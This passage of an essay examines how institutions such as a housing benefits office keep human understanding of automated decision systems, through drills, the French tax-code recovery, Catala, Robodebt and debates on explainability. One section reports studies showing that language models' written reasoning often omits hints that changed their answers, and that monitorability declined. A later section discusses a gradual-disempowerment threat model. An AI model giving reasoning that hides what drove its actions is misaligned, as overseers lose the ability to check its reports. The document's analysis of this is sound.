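Before an experienced officer leaves, her successor should interview her about particular cases, because a general question such as "What do you know about the risk score?" is almost impossible to answer. He should take five awkward files, say what he would do with each, and let her disagree. According to Naur, people show they hold the theory of a system by responding well to a new demand, so the interview should also include changes that nobody has made yet, such as moving the deadline from 30 days to 45.

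Bainbridge's remedy is manual handling. Each officer could decide a few closed claims a month without seeing the score or the outcome, then compare her decision with the system's. Because the claims are closed, the exercise doesn't delay or change any tenant's result. Officers should work each claim from application to letter. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, draws on older research on work design to argue that a good task includes preparation, planning, execution and control, and that automation should not leave people with only marginal tasks.

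Every rule should also have a named owner who can say why it exists, what depends on it and when it should change. One of the practitioners' sources proposes measuring the percentage of rules whose reason nobody knows. If the office has 40 rules and can't explain 12 of them, the figure is 30%. Tavantzis and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether this figure predicts how well people can modify a system.

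Finally, a comprehension gate stops a change until someone shows that they understand it. One source proposes that at least one person must fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes live. Another describes an AI agent that quizzes programmers and blocks their code until they can explain it. With this kind of gate, the office would not have installed the January release until a staff member could say which claims it would affect.

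| Practice | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Walkthroughs, rotation and comprehension gates | Practitioners recommend them; Tavantzis and colleagues call for studies of whether they work |
| Handover interviews | Practitioners recommend talking to former maintainers; Naur's compiler case suggests that advice alone is not enough |
| Periodic manual handling | Bainbridge and van de Sande and colleagues recommend it, but neither tested it |
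| Named owner for each rule | A sensible extension of the advice on code ownership, and equally untested in the review |
| Guided tours of code | Some promising results with newcomers |

### Cognitive Tours

The last row of the table is the basis for a new tool. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a website where people build guided tours that explain a software system. Each stop on a tour can be a user's need, a design decision, a piece of code, a test or an open question. The tour's creator links and orders the stops and writes a commentary on why each one matters.

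For the housing office, a tour called "Why do we ask for payslips?" might start at the scheme's income limit and continue to the risk score, the threshold of 60, the note that ties the threshold to version 3, and the 30-day rule. It could end by saying that nobody knows why the rule allows 30 days. That last stop alone would be useful to a newcomer, because most manuals leave out what nobody knows.

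The tool's AI compares the tours with recent changes to the code, points out descriptions that may be out of date and suggests new stops. It then asks the author questions, and drafts text only on request. Storey wants people to do the writing because she expects them to learn from choosing and explaining what matters. An earlier version, about 20 years ago, struggled because people found the tours hard to maintain as the software changed, and she hopes AI will reduce that work.

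Her evidence so far is her own use of the tool over six months. One evening she made more than 20 changes to the software with AI help and recorded none of them in her tours. The next day, the tool's first suggestion was about a decision that contradicted an older decision record she had never updated. A colleague joining that day would have read the opposite of what the code did. She wrote the new record some days later, found the work tedious, and says it helped her when she returned to the project after a few weeks.

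This shows that the tool can find an outdated record, but not that tours help a team understand its system better, and Storey doesn't claim that they do. She plans to compare tours written by people, by AI and by both together, partly on how well readers can predict what the software will do. She also cites an earlier study of AI-generated tours, in which the explanations tended to be repetitive and too detailed.

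### A reconstruction drill

An office can adopt all of these practices and still not know whether they work. A reconstruction drill would test this directly. It builds on the test that Reid and colleagues suggest for agents' records, and adds a sealed account and a prediction. The housing office could run it as follows:

1. Every week, an auditor picks a few new decisions at random. The people who handled them write down what happened and why, and the auditor seals their account.
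2. A year later, the auditor draws 30 of those decisions at random and gives each one to a member of staff who had no part in it, along with the records that the office normally keeps. The reader may not ask colleagues or the supplier.
3. The reader writes down what the office decided, on whose authority, on what evidence and with which versions of the software.
4. The reader predicts what would have happened if one fact had been different.
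5. The auditor compares the reader's account with the sealed one and runs the changed case through a copy of the system as it was. The reader passes only if both answers are right.

Without the sealed account, an auditor would have only the same file as the reader, and could check whether the reader's story is consistent but not whether it is true. The account may still be wrong, because the people who handled the tenant's claim in March did not know what the January release had done.

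The prediction can catch that mistake. Suppose the reader has the tenant's file and a manual for version 3 of the risk model, which added 10 points for a recent move. Asked what would have happened if she had not moved, he subtracts 10 from her score of 71, gets 61, and predicts that the office would still have asked for payslips and refused her. But version 4 adds 25 points for a move, so the copy returns 46 and no request goes out. His wrong prediction shows that he didn't understand the refusal, even though he described it correctly.

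### How much a perfect score proves

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that all *n* readers succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 successes out of 30, the bound is 9.5%. An office that refuses 10,000 claims a year could therefore get a perfect score and still be unable to explain as many as 950 of the refusals. The table also gives the bounds for larger drills and for drills with one failure.

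| Cases | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

The calculation assumes that the auditor draws the cases at random and that one result doesn't affect another. If one gifted officer reads all 30 files, the result reflects her ability, not the office's, so the files should go to many officers, including new ones.

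A random draw can also miss a rare kind of failure. If 3% of refusals depend on a scanned document that nobody can trace, a drill of 30 refusals has a 40% chance of including none. The auditor should therefore add some unusual and disputed cases, and report them separately so they don't distort the estimate for ordinary cases.

### Cost, rehearsal and confidence

If a reader needs two hours for each case and the auditor one, a drill of 30 cases takes 90 hours, plus the time to write the sealed accounts. Manual handling takes more time. If twelve officers each work through two closed claims a month, at 90 minutes a claim, they spend 432 hours a year in total, about a quarter of one full-time job. A small office could start with refusals, which tenants are most likely to contest.

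*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from a research lab at the bank Santander, proposes a way to decide where such effort is most needed. The method calculates the share of working time in a process that belongs to automated tasks, and gives a warning at 80% or more. If a claim involves 50 minutes of work and software does 42 of them, the share is 84%. However, the method gives no warning if regulation requires a person at any step, even if that person would spend only four seconds approving each refusal. The researchers have applied the method only to stylised job profiles.

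A drill may not test understanding if staff can rehearse their answers. If they know that the auditor always asks about the 30-day rule, they will memorise an explanation of it. Using new cases and changing a different fact each time helps, because staff can't memorise every prediction. The auditor should also copy the records before announcing which files were chosen, or someone may tidy them first.

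People have more reason to rehearse for a comprehension test if their own scores affect their careers. Tavantzis and colleagues advise measuring comprehension only for whole teams and using the results to decide where people need to share knowledge. Otherwise, staff may hide what they don't know. Similarly, a manager whose bonus depends on the pass rate has a reason to choose easier questions.

Staff may misjudge how well they understand the system, so asking them is less reliable than testing them, though much easier. The programmers in the planted-errors experiment were only partly aware of what they had missed. Officers use the same screens every day and most claims go as expected, so they can feel sure of a system without ever having had to explain an odd result. Polished text may add to their confidence. One programmer in the practitioners' review admitted that AI-assisted code looks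 so tidy that he is inclined to think it is fine.

Readers' confidence is still worth recording in the drill. Before the auditor marks each answer, the reader can state how likely it is to be right. If readers say they are 90% sure of each answer on 20 cases but get only 12 right, the office can't rely on their confidence. It should look first at the cases where a reader was certain but wrong, because in ordinary work nobody would have asked for a second opinion on them.

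## Can lost understanding be recovered?

When a drill turns up a refusal that nobody can explain, the office has to find out what the system did and why someone built it that way. If the system still runs, an engineer can answer the first question by guessing at a rule and testing the guess with a made-up claim. She can't discover the reason for the rule by experiment, because a 30-day deadline works the same whether its author was allowing for slow post or copied the number from another scheme.

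### The French income-tax calculator

France's tax authority, the Direction générale des Finances publiques (DGFiP), calculates income tax with rules written in M, a private language from 1990. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) describes how Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko worked out what M means. The rules came to about 90,000 lines, which the authority's compiler turned into 535,000 lines of C, a common programming language.

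M could run the calculation only once, from start to finish. In the 1990s the authority began to run it twice with slightly different values, so that taxpayers could see the effect of a reform. By 1995, five years after M was designed, the authority could edit its tax rules but lacked the expertise to extend the language, so its programmers began to write the extra logic in C. That layer came to handle many special cases and grew to 35,000 lines, which the authority kept secret for fear that someone might exploit a security flaw.

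After many requests from the public, the authority published most of the M rules, but publication alone did not make them understandable. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computing society, reprints 17 lines of the code that calculated tax on 2020 incomes and calls it "mission impossible" to work out from those lines which article of law they implement.

The researchers began with the authority's public tax simulator. They made up households, entered them by hand and compared the simulator's answers with what they expected from their own reading of the rules. When the two differed, they changed their reading. The authority took them seriously because of these results and let them read its compiler's source code in its offices, provided they took no information away. They understood the secret C layer and some of M's odder operations only after reading this code. Working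 out the language took more than a year.

### What a blank box means

Much of the difficulty came from boxes that taxpayers leave empty. This rule, adapted from one of the researchers' simplified examples, gives a larger tax break to households with three or more children:

```
BREAK = if (CHILDREN + 0 > 2)
        then max(MINBREAK, TAX * 20 / 100)
        else MINBREAK endif;
```

If the minimum break is €200 and the household owes €3,000, it gets €600 (20% of €3,000) with three children and €200 with two. The "+ 0" matters because M does not treat a blank as zero.

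| Calculation in M | Result |
| --- | --- |
| blank + blank | blank |
| blank + 0 | 0 |
| 500 − blank | 500 |
| 500 × blank | blank |
| blank > 2 | blank |
| 500 ÷ 0 | 0 |

If a childless couple leaves the box for children empty, adding zero turns the blank into 0, and they get their €200. An engineer could easily tidy away the "+ 0". The comparison would then be blank, and so would the whole tax break. A later rule that subtracted the break from €3,000 would subtract nothing, and the couple would pay €200 too much without anyone seeing an error message.

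The old compiler explains some of this behaviour, because it turns every rule into two calculations with the same formula. The first uses the actual numbers. The second replaces each number with 1 and each blank with 0, to work out whether there is a result. For 500 + blank, the second gives 1 + 0 = 1, so there is a result. For 500 × blank, it gives 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is blank. The researchers could therefore say how the behaviour arises, but not whether M's designers intended it. The designers may have thought it a sensible way to treat a form on which most boxes stay empty, or it may have been an accident that later rules came to depend on.

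The same question applies to rounding. To round a positive amount, M adds 0.50005 instead of the usual 0.5 and drops the decimals, so €100.49996 becomes €101. Someone may have chosen the extra 0.00005 to stop tiny arithmetic errors from making an exact half round down, but that is a guess.

Experiments can at least show which features matter. Every test still passed when the researchers recalculated it with far more precise numbers, but some answers came out wrong when they changed how the computer rounds its intermediate results. The housing office could similarly rerun old claims with a deadline of 20 or 45 days and see who gains or loses. It would then know much of what it needs to know before changing the rule, whatever the rule's author intended.

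Once they knew what M meant, Merigoux and colleagues could also extract the part of the program relevant to a particular question. The full calculation has 656,020 simple instructions, but people whose tax depends only on marital status and salaries need just 553, which a patient person could read in a day.

### What a perfect score showed

The authority's lawyers write test households by hand every year. The researchers had access to only some of these tests. They extracted 476 usable cases from them and matched the official result in every case. By September 2022 their new compiler, Mlang, passed all the authority's private tests for incomes from 2018 to 2021, according to the project's own description (MLanguage, *The Mlang compiler*).

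The lawyers had chosen the 476 cases rather than sampling them at random, and the set did not include tests of the special rules that apply after an audit. Even for a random sample of that size, a perfect score would put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 0.6%, or nearly 190,000 households in a country that taxes 30 million. The researchers therefore used software to invent about 30,000 more households, and kept 275 that together covered the same parts of the calculation as the full 30,000. These tests reached parts that the official ones had not, and exposed a few bugs in Mlang itself.

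A complete match would show that Mlang reproduces the authority's calculation but, as MLanguage points out, not that the calculation follows the law. If a programmer misread a paragraph in 1998 and the lawyers' tests missed it, Mlang would repeat the mistake.

It is harder to establish whether Mlang now calculates real tax bills. The researchers wrote in 2020 that the authority had approved a start on replacing the old system, and they expected all French returns to go through Mlang within a few years. OCamlPro (2022), a software company, said it was strengthening the compiler for production use. The authority has had its own public copy since about late January 2026, listed in the French government's catalogue (code.gouv.fr, *Mlang*). The researchers' copy became read-only on 30 January. This looks like a handover, but none of these sources confirms that Mlang is in production.

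A handover would matter as much as the code, because if the authority's own staff don't learn what the researchers learned, the authority will only have replaced one small group of experts with another.

Starting afresh, as Naur advised, would have carried its own risks. The French military tried three times to rewrite its payroll system, which had to handle 174 bonuses and supplements. The programmers were cut off from the people who knew the military's rules. One result was a monthly payment of three cents, and the state eventually scrapped the system. Canada expected its Phoenix payroll system to save $70 million a year, but it caused pay problems for more than half of the country's civil servants and $2.2 billion in unplanned spending. Such failures have many causes, but an old program may be the only complete record of the special cases, so it is worth reading before it is switched off.

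### Catala: writing the code beside the law

It would be better not to lose the connection between code and law in the first place. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021), in *Catala*, present a programming language for this purpose. A programmer copies a paragraph of the law into the file and writes its translation directly underneath, ideally with a lawyer at the same desk. An imaginary version of the housing office's deadline might look like this:

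```
14(1) The office shall refuse a claim if evidence
it has requested is still missing after 30 days.

    definition deadline equals 30 day

14(2) During a postal strike, the period is 45 days.

    exception definition deadline
      under condition postal_strike
      consequence equals 45 day
```

Laws usually state a general rule and add exceptions later, sometimes many pages on. In most programming languages, a programmer has to merge these into one chain of conditions, which makes it hard to match a line of code to a paragraph of the law. In Catala, each exception can stay where the law has it, and the compiler combines them.

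This would have helped with the engineer's emergency patch for six postcodes. In a Catala file, the patch would have had no paragraph of the scheme above it, so her successor would have seen at once that it had no basis there.

A Catala program also stops if the law gives two answers. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) uses the example of a hypothetical 20% income tax, with a rate of 10% for households that earn no more than $10,000 and 15% for those with three or more children. A family with four children and an income of $9,000 qualifies for both exceptions. In an ordinary language, the program might apply whichever exception the programmer wrote first, and charge $900 or $1,350. In Catala, it reports a conflict unless someone has specified which exception takes priority, and a lawyer should make that choice.

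Translating a law into code also exposes what its drafters left unspecified. Under section 121 of the US tax code, people can exclude some of the profit from selling a home if they owned it and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. To write this rule in Catala, the team had to specify that two years means 730 days and that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap. When they translated the rules for France's family benefits, they also found a bug in the official program.

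Goutagny and colleagues list three kinds of error that Catala can't rule out: crashes such as division by zero, misreadings of the law by the people who translate it into code, and gaps or contradictions in the law itself. They built a tool that generates test cases to find crashes and contradictions. For France's housing benefits, whose Catala version runs to 19,655 lines including the legal text, the tool generated 186,390 cases in under seven hours of computing time. A lawyer who spent a minute on each would need about 3,100 hours to check them for misreadings, so she would have to check only a selection.

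Catala records the legal authority for each line, which is one kind of reason and probably the first a court would ask for. It doesn't record why the scheme's drafters chose 30 days, unless they explained it in the text.

Catala is also suited to only some kinds of decision. Grimmelmann (2022), in *Programming Languages and Law*, argues that formal languages work best in areas of law that use rules rather than standards, where people value clarity and the same structures recur. "Refuse after 30 days" is a rule, while "allow a reasonable time" is a standard, and a programmer who turned that standard into a number would be making law. In the housing office, Catala would suit the rules engine, but not an officer's judgement about whether a payslip is genuine, or the risk model, whose learned numbers don't correspond to any paragraph of the law. A Catala version of the law would also leave out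 the threshold of 60, which comes from an office procedure, but the office could write its procedures in the same form.

### Can AI read the old code?

Language models can read unfamiliar code and within minutes suggest what it does, so a recovery like the French one might now take much less than a year. Good independent figures on their accuracy tend to cover outdated models.

*Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) tested comments that models wrote for a health-records system in MUMPS, a language from the 1960s, and for programs in IBM mainframe assembly language. Human reviewers found the comments generally complete, useful and free of invented facts, though assembly caused more trouble. But none of the automatic measures tested was a good guide to comment quality. An organisation with a million lines of old code therefore can't rely on these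 measures to find the bad comments, and someone has to check a sample by hand.

Translations are easier to judge because a programmer can run them. *CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had models translate 100 C projects into Rust, a newer language, and used tests to decide whether each translation worked. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced 15 working translations at the first attempt. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so that figure is a poor guide to what they can do in late 2026, but running a translation against tests is still the right way to check it.

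A private language like M would be a harder test, because a model may have seen little or none of it in training. The model might well assume that a blank counts as zero, and would then give a clear but wrong explanation of the tax-break rule. The French method would catch the error, because the office would check the model's reading by running the old system on a household with an empty box. This requires the office to still have the old system in working order.

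Storey warns that generated documentation can give the appearance of understanding. A clear page about the rules engine used to be some evidence that its author understood the engine, because such a page was hard to write otherwise. Now a model can produce the page without anyone in the office learning how the engine works.

The danger is greater with the reasons for a rule. An officer who asks a model why the limit is 30 days may get the answer that it balances prompt decisions against fairness to claimants. The same answer would fit 20 days or 45, so it doesn't explain why 30 was chosen. Once somebody pastes it into the manual, the next reader will take it for the original reason.

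A model can be more useful for searching years of minutes, emails and old change requests for anything written when the office adopted the rule. An officer can then open the document, check its date and see whether it supports what the model reported. The manual should show which reasons come from such documents and which are later guesses.

### When an AI explains itself

An officer can also ask an AI agent why it did something, but the answer, like the reasoning text in the agent's log, is weak evidence of what determined the action.

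Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

Later models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not always reveal what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two of these models by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models are not necessarily better in this respect. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell from a model's reasoning and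 actions what it is doing, had decreased.

The office should therefore treat an agent's explanation like a witness's memory. If the agent writes that it refused a claim because of the tenant's income, an officer knows where to start looking, but she still has to check whether the agent opened the payslips.

### Explanations that predict new cases

An explanation is more useful if it lets someone predict what the system will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested models' explanations this way in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too, and can check by asking it. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led readers to the wrong prediction, and the more plausible explanations did not lead to more accurate predictions.

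The housing office could sort the explanations it gets from AI by what would show them to be wrong.

| Explanation from an AI | How the office could check it |
| --- | --- |
| The rules engine refuses a claim on day 30 | Run a test claim on which a request has been open for exactly 30 days; the engine should wait |
| A recent move adds 10 points to the risk score | Score the same household with and without the move; version 4 adds 25 |
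| The manager chose 60 because officers could check only 40 files a week | Look for a note or email from the time |
| The agent skipped the scans because the post was delayed | Rerun the agent many times with and without the news of a delay, and compare how often it searches |
| The 30-day limit balances speed and fairness | None, since any limit would fit |

The first check works because it uses the one day on which the correct rule and the mistaken one differ. A thousand ordinary claims might not include that day, so the office should look for cases where rival explanations predict different results. It should also keep the test cases from the model until the explanation is final, or the model may fit its explanation to them.

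An explanation that correctly predicts a model's scores on old cases may fail on new ones. For example, an explanation of the fraud model that leaves out the late address records could predict every score correctly until someone makes those records arrive sooner. The office should repeat the test after any change to the data, even if nobody has changed the model.

An officer should also make the predictions, because a good result from the AI shows only that the AI can predict the rules engine. She should read the explanation, put it away and then predict the outcomes, as in a reconstruction drill. If she gets them right, the office again has someone who understands that part of the system.

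## Is human understanding needed if the system works?

Training an officer to predict what the rules engine will do takes hours that she could spend on claims. If the engine decides those claims correctly, a manager can fairly ask why anybody needs to understand it. Weizenbaum took the answer for granted, but it needs an argument.

### An argument in four steps

One defence of understanding goes like this:

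1. An institution must answer for its decisions.
2. It can't answer for a decision without giving the true reasons for it.
3. Somebody must be able to judge those reasons and change the system if they are bad.
4. People in the institution must therefore understand the system well enough to do so.

A benefits office has to answer to the tenants it refuses, if only because the law says so, but an institution can sometimes answer without giving reasons. The city could promise back payments and some compensation to every tenant it wrongly refused, without explaining the refusals. That might satisfy tenants who had lost only money, provided somebody could still tell which refusals were wrong, but it would not help a tenant who had lost her home before the money came.

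Whether the reasons have to be true is a harder question. Suppose the tenant's income really was too high, so the refusal was correct even though nobody had checked. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) distinguishes a "mere justification", which states that a decision was permissible, from an explanation, which describes how and why it came about. He thinks a person who got the right result may have little to complain about. But the rest of the community does have a complaint, because it gave the office power on certain conditions and can't tell whether the office met them. True reasons also matter in practice, because an office that was right by accident has no grounds to expect to be right next time.

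Some sceptics reply that people rarely know their true reasons for a decision either, and make up reasons afterwards. Lazar answers that an institution can explain its decisions without knowing what anyone was thinking. It can describe the procedure, the evidence, the rule, who had authority, and whether similar cases were treated the same way. The housing office could do all this without knowing how its risk model combines its inputs, and Lazar agrees that the public doesn't need that technical detail.

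The argument is weakest where it concludes that people *in the institution* must understand. A court, a regulator or a hired expert could judge the reasons instead, as the Dutch data protection authority did with the childcare benefits model. But outsiders usually get involved late and depend on what insiders kept. A court can also strike down a rule without being able to write a workable replacement. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that someone with access and authority must be able to work out the reasons, and that the institution must keep this possible. In daily work, that person will nearly always be a member of staff.

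### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The ethicist Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine is right to use treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain. For half a century they have prescribed lithium to steady patients' moods, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials and experience justified the use of both drugs.

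Plausible theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from patients with breast cancer, because their theory of the disease predicted that this would lead to fewer recurrences. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. London therefore thinks a general preference for AI that people can follow over AI that is more accurate will harm or kill some patients. He would let a hospital use a black box only for the exact task on which it had passed tests. He would also want it compared with ordinary care in trials and monitored afterwards.

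His argument fits large organisations well. No hospital director understands anaesthesia, pharmacy and payroll, and patients accept this as long as somebody checks the results.

Claimants might make the same choice as London's patients. Suppose a housing office could use either of two systems to decide 10,000 claims. One uses rules that anyone can follow and wrongly refuses 600 people, while the other is a black box and wrongly refuses 300. Most people would choose the black box if they didn't yet know how their own claims would turn out, especially if it were also faster.

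Explanations change the sum, because a tenant who knows the reason for a refusal can contest it. Let *e* be the number of wrong refusals and *c* the share of them that appeals correct. The number of people left with a wrong refusal is

*e*(1 − *c*)

If appeals correct 10% of the black box's errors, 270 people still have a wrong refusal. The open system does better only if appeals correct more than 55% of its errors. That rate would be hard to reach, because many people may not appeal a wrong decision. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, later reversed most of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The better argument for the open system is that staff who see why it makes errors can fix the rule for everyone, including people who never appeal.

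*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues, however, that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together. It also matters whether the AI acts alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation. The housing office's rules engine resembles the autonomous kind because it refuses people with no officer involved.

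Lazar replies to London that people accept unexplained treatments because researchers can test them, because patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and because doctor and patient want the same thing. All three conditions are often missing when an institution uses a computer to exercise power. For example, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a model predicts that he would commit a crime, nobody can find out whether he would have committed one.

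Lazar is right about the jail, but a benefits office can test more than he acknowledges. For most claimants, payslips will show whether they meet the income limit. The office could also pick claims at random for extra checks and see whether the risk score finds fraud better than chance. Trust and shared interests are harder to establish, since an office under orders to save money has different interests from the tenant.

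### Separate answers that collide

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries about what happens when unexplained answers pile up, though he doesn't object to using a single drug without knowing how it works. In *Intellectual Debt* (2019), he uses that term for what people build up when they accept a machine's answers without trying to find out why they are right.

One risk is that a system with good past results may still fail on unusual cases. Zittrain describes how MIT students altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, yet Google's image recogniser classified it as guacamole with complete confidence. Someone trying to evade a fraud model can look for such cases.

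The other risk is that systems interact. In 2011 a biologist found an ordinary used book about flies on sale at Amazon for $1.7 million. One seller's software set its price each day at 0.9983 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper. The rival apparently didn't own a copy and planned to buy one if an order came in, so its software charged 1.27059 times the first seller's price. Each rule makes sense alone, and a child could follow either. Together they multiply the price by

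0.9983 × 1.27059 ≈ 1.268

in every round. At that rate, a book that starts at $100 passes $1.7 million after 41 rounds. Neither seller could have foreseen this from its own rule, because the price runs away only if the product of the two numbers is more than 1.

The tenant's refusal also came from parts that were each defensible on their own, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem. An office with ten systems has 45 pairs to test and 1,013 possible combinations of two or more.

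London's defenders can fairly answer that organisations should test the whole chain from application to letter. The housing office could do this and would have noticed the effect of the January release, but the book sellers could not, because neither controlled the other's software. Zittrain notes that intellectual debt can build up between systems that no one has formally connected, so it has no obvious owner. He suggests a balance sheet that records where people rely on answers without a theory. An office could add a column to its inventory to mark the systems whose results it can check but not explain.

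### What those with power owe

For Lazar, even a chain that passed every test would not be enough. He holds that one person's power over another conflicts with freedom, equality and self-government unless the right people use it, in the right way, for good ends. He thinks power fails these standards if the people under it can't tell whether it meets them.

Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 litter wardens. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day a warden orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, but neither he nor anyone else can prove that he is a warden. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority. On this view, a record of who approved the threshold of 60 is part of what entitles an officer to act on it.

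Lazar thinks institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person who receives the decision. This helps answer the common objection that fraudsters will exploit whatever they learn about a system, because an office can explain its risk model in confidence to elected councillors or an auditor. Lazar's view also means the office doesn't have to explain every decision in advance, as long as it can explain any one on request.

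Someone who cares only about results can reject all this. Lazar replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. That reply will persuade people who already value self-government for its own sake, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they should give up for it. Lazar accepts that other considerations can sometimes override the demand for explanations. His argument is strongest for public bodies and large platforms, and has little force against a shop that uses an opaque model to order its stock.

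### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a difficult case for both sides. The government designed it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". According to the published summary of the Royal Commission's report on the scheme, this method neither gave accurate results nor followed the legal rules for calculating income.

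The method took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights. In an invented example, a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and correctly receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages to $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100, she appears entitled to only $50. The system then bills her $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

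People could understand this without a computer scientist's help. Every debt would have been unlawful even if the office had fully and truthfully explained the calculation to each recipient.

London's supporters can say that a simple trial, comparing a few hundred averaged debts with people's payslips, would have exposed the inaccuracy. But testing a method's accuracy doesn't show whether it is lawful. To establish that, someone has to know the rule and compare it with the statute. It also matters who decides what "works" means. A manager who measured only the money coming in would have called the scheme a success, although The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

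Plenty of people could see the problem. The table sets out, in simplified form, what different groups knew and could do.

| Who | What they knew or heard | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipients | What they had really earned each fortnight | Dispute their own debts |
| Tribunal members | That averaging could not support the debts before them | Overturn the decision in a particular case |
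| Public servants and lawyers | In some cases, that the scheme might be unlawful | Advise and warn |
| Ministers | Repeated concerns from outside and inside government | Stop the scheme |
| Federal Court | The legal arguments, in a case it decided in 2019 | Declare the method unlawful |

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals struck down income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The New Daily reports evidence that officials ignored advice about its legality. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, accuses ministers in the previous government of dismissing or ignoring concerns for almost five years. That accusation comes from their political opponents, but the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, also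 criticised officials, describing "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis in her preface, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

Understanding was therefore not enough, because the people who understood the fault mostly lacked the power to end the scheme, and too few of those with the power wanted to know about it. Lazar cites Robodebt as a case where an explanation revealed that a system was applying rules it should not have applied, but this happened slowly. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, but the government kept it going for almost three more years.

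An institution can adopt procedures that link knowledge of a fault to the power to act on it. For example, the housing office could suspend any rule after losing five appeals against it on the same ground, until its chief lawyer defends the rule in writing. The councillors would then know that she was aware of the fault.

### If institutions need people less

Some researchers fear a much larger loss of control. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that small steps in the use of AI could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning here a permanent loss of human influence over the future. No AI would have to be hostile, and no single breakthrough would have to occur. Their argument has four main premises:

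- Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and participation.
- AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in most of those roles.
- Competition will push institutions to use it, and those that hold back will lose ground.
- Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and people will have fewer ways to correct them.

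The premise that governments protect people because they depend on their labour is open to doubt. Governments that relied entirely on human labour have treated people terribly, and Robodebt had human officials at every level. Many countries also pay pensions to people who no longer work, perhaps because pensioners vote. If votes and laws protect people more than their usefulness does, people could keep some protection after AI takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that losing economic power also weakens people's influence over politics and culture.

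*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. That assumption may not hold, since mass unemployment or a series of scandals might lead voters to stop the process. The evidence for the whole chain of events is also thin. It rests on incentives and present trends, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for more research and data.

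People could understand exactly how they were losing influence and still be unable to stop it, much as recipients understood Robodebt but couldn't stop it. But they need some understanding to make good use of the powers they keep. A voter who doesn't know that a supplier's update caused a wave of refusals can't hold anyone responsible for it.

Besides catching mistakes, people inside an institution can object to what it does and be held to account for it. The Robodebt inquiry heard 115 witnesses. Some public servants had objected at the time, and others had to answer for what they had hidden. If AI agents had run the scheme, there might have been no clerk to object and far fewer officials to question. This gives the housing office a reason to keep people who understand its system, even if they rarely improve a decision, but it is much weaker evidence that whole societies will drift from human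 interests.

### Understanding as a purpose of design

Most arguments for human understanding assume that people will find errors. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, ask what reasons for it remain if AI produces and checks its results so well that people can't make them more accurate. They wrote after OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated mathematics in October 2026, and mathematicians objected that solving problems is not the same as helping people understand them.

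Zhu and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency, give four reasons to want understanding:

| Reason | What it would mean in the housing office |
| --- | --- |
| To decide what to pursue | Councillors see the effects of a 20-day and a 45-day limit, and reconsider what they want |
| To act effectively | An engineer finds out why refusals rose in January |
| To govern together | Tenants learn who approved the threshold and who bears its costs |
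| For its own sake | An officer is curious about how the model works |

Only the second reason depends on people being useful for finding faults. The others would remain if the software never made a mistake.

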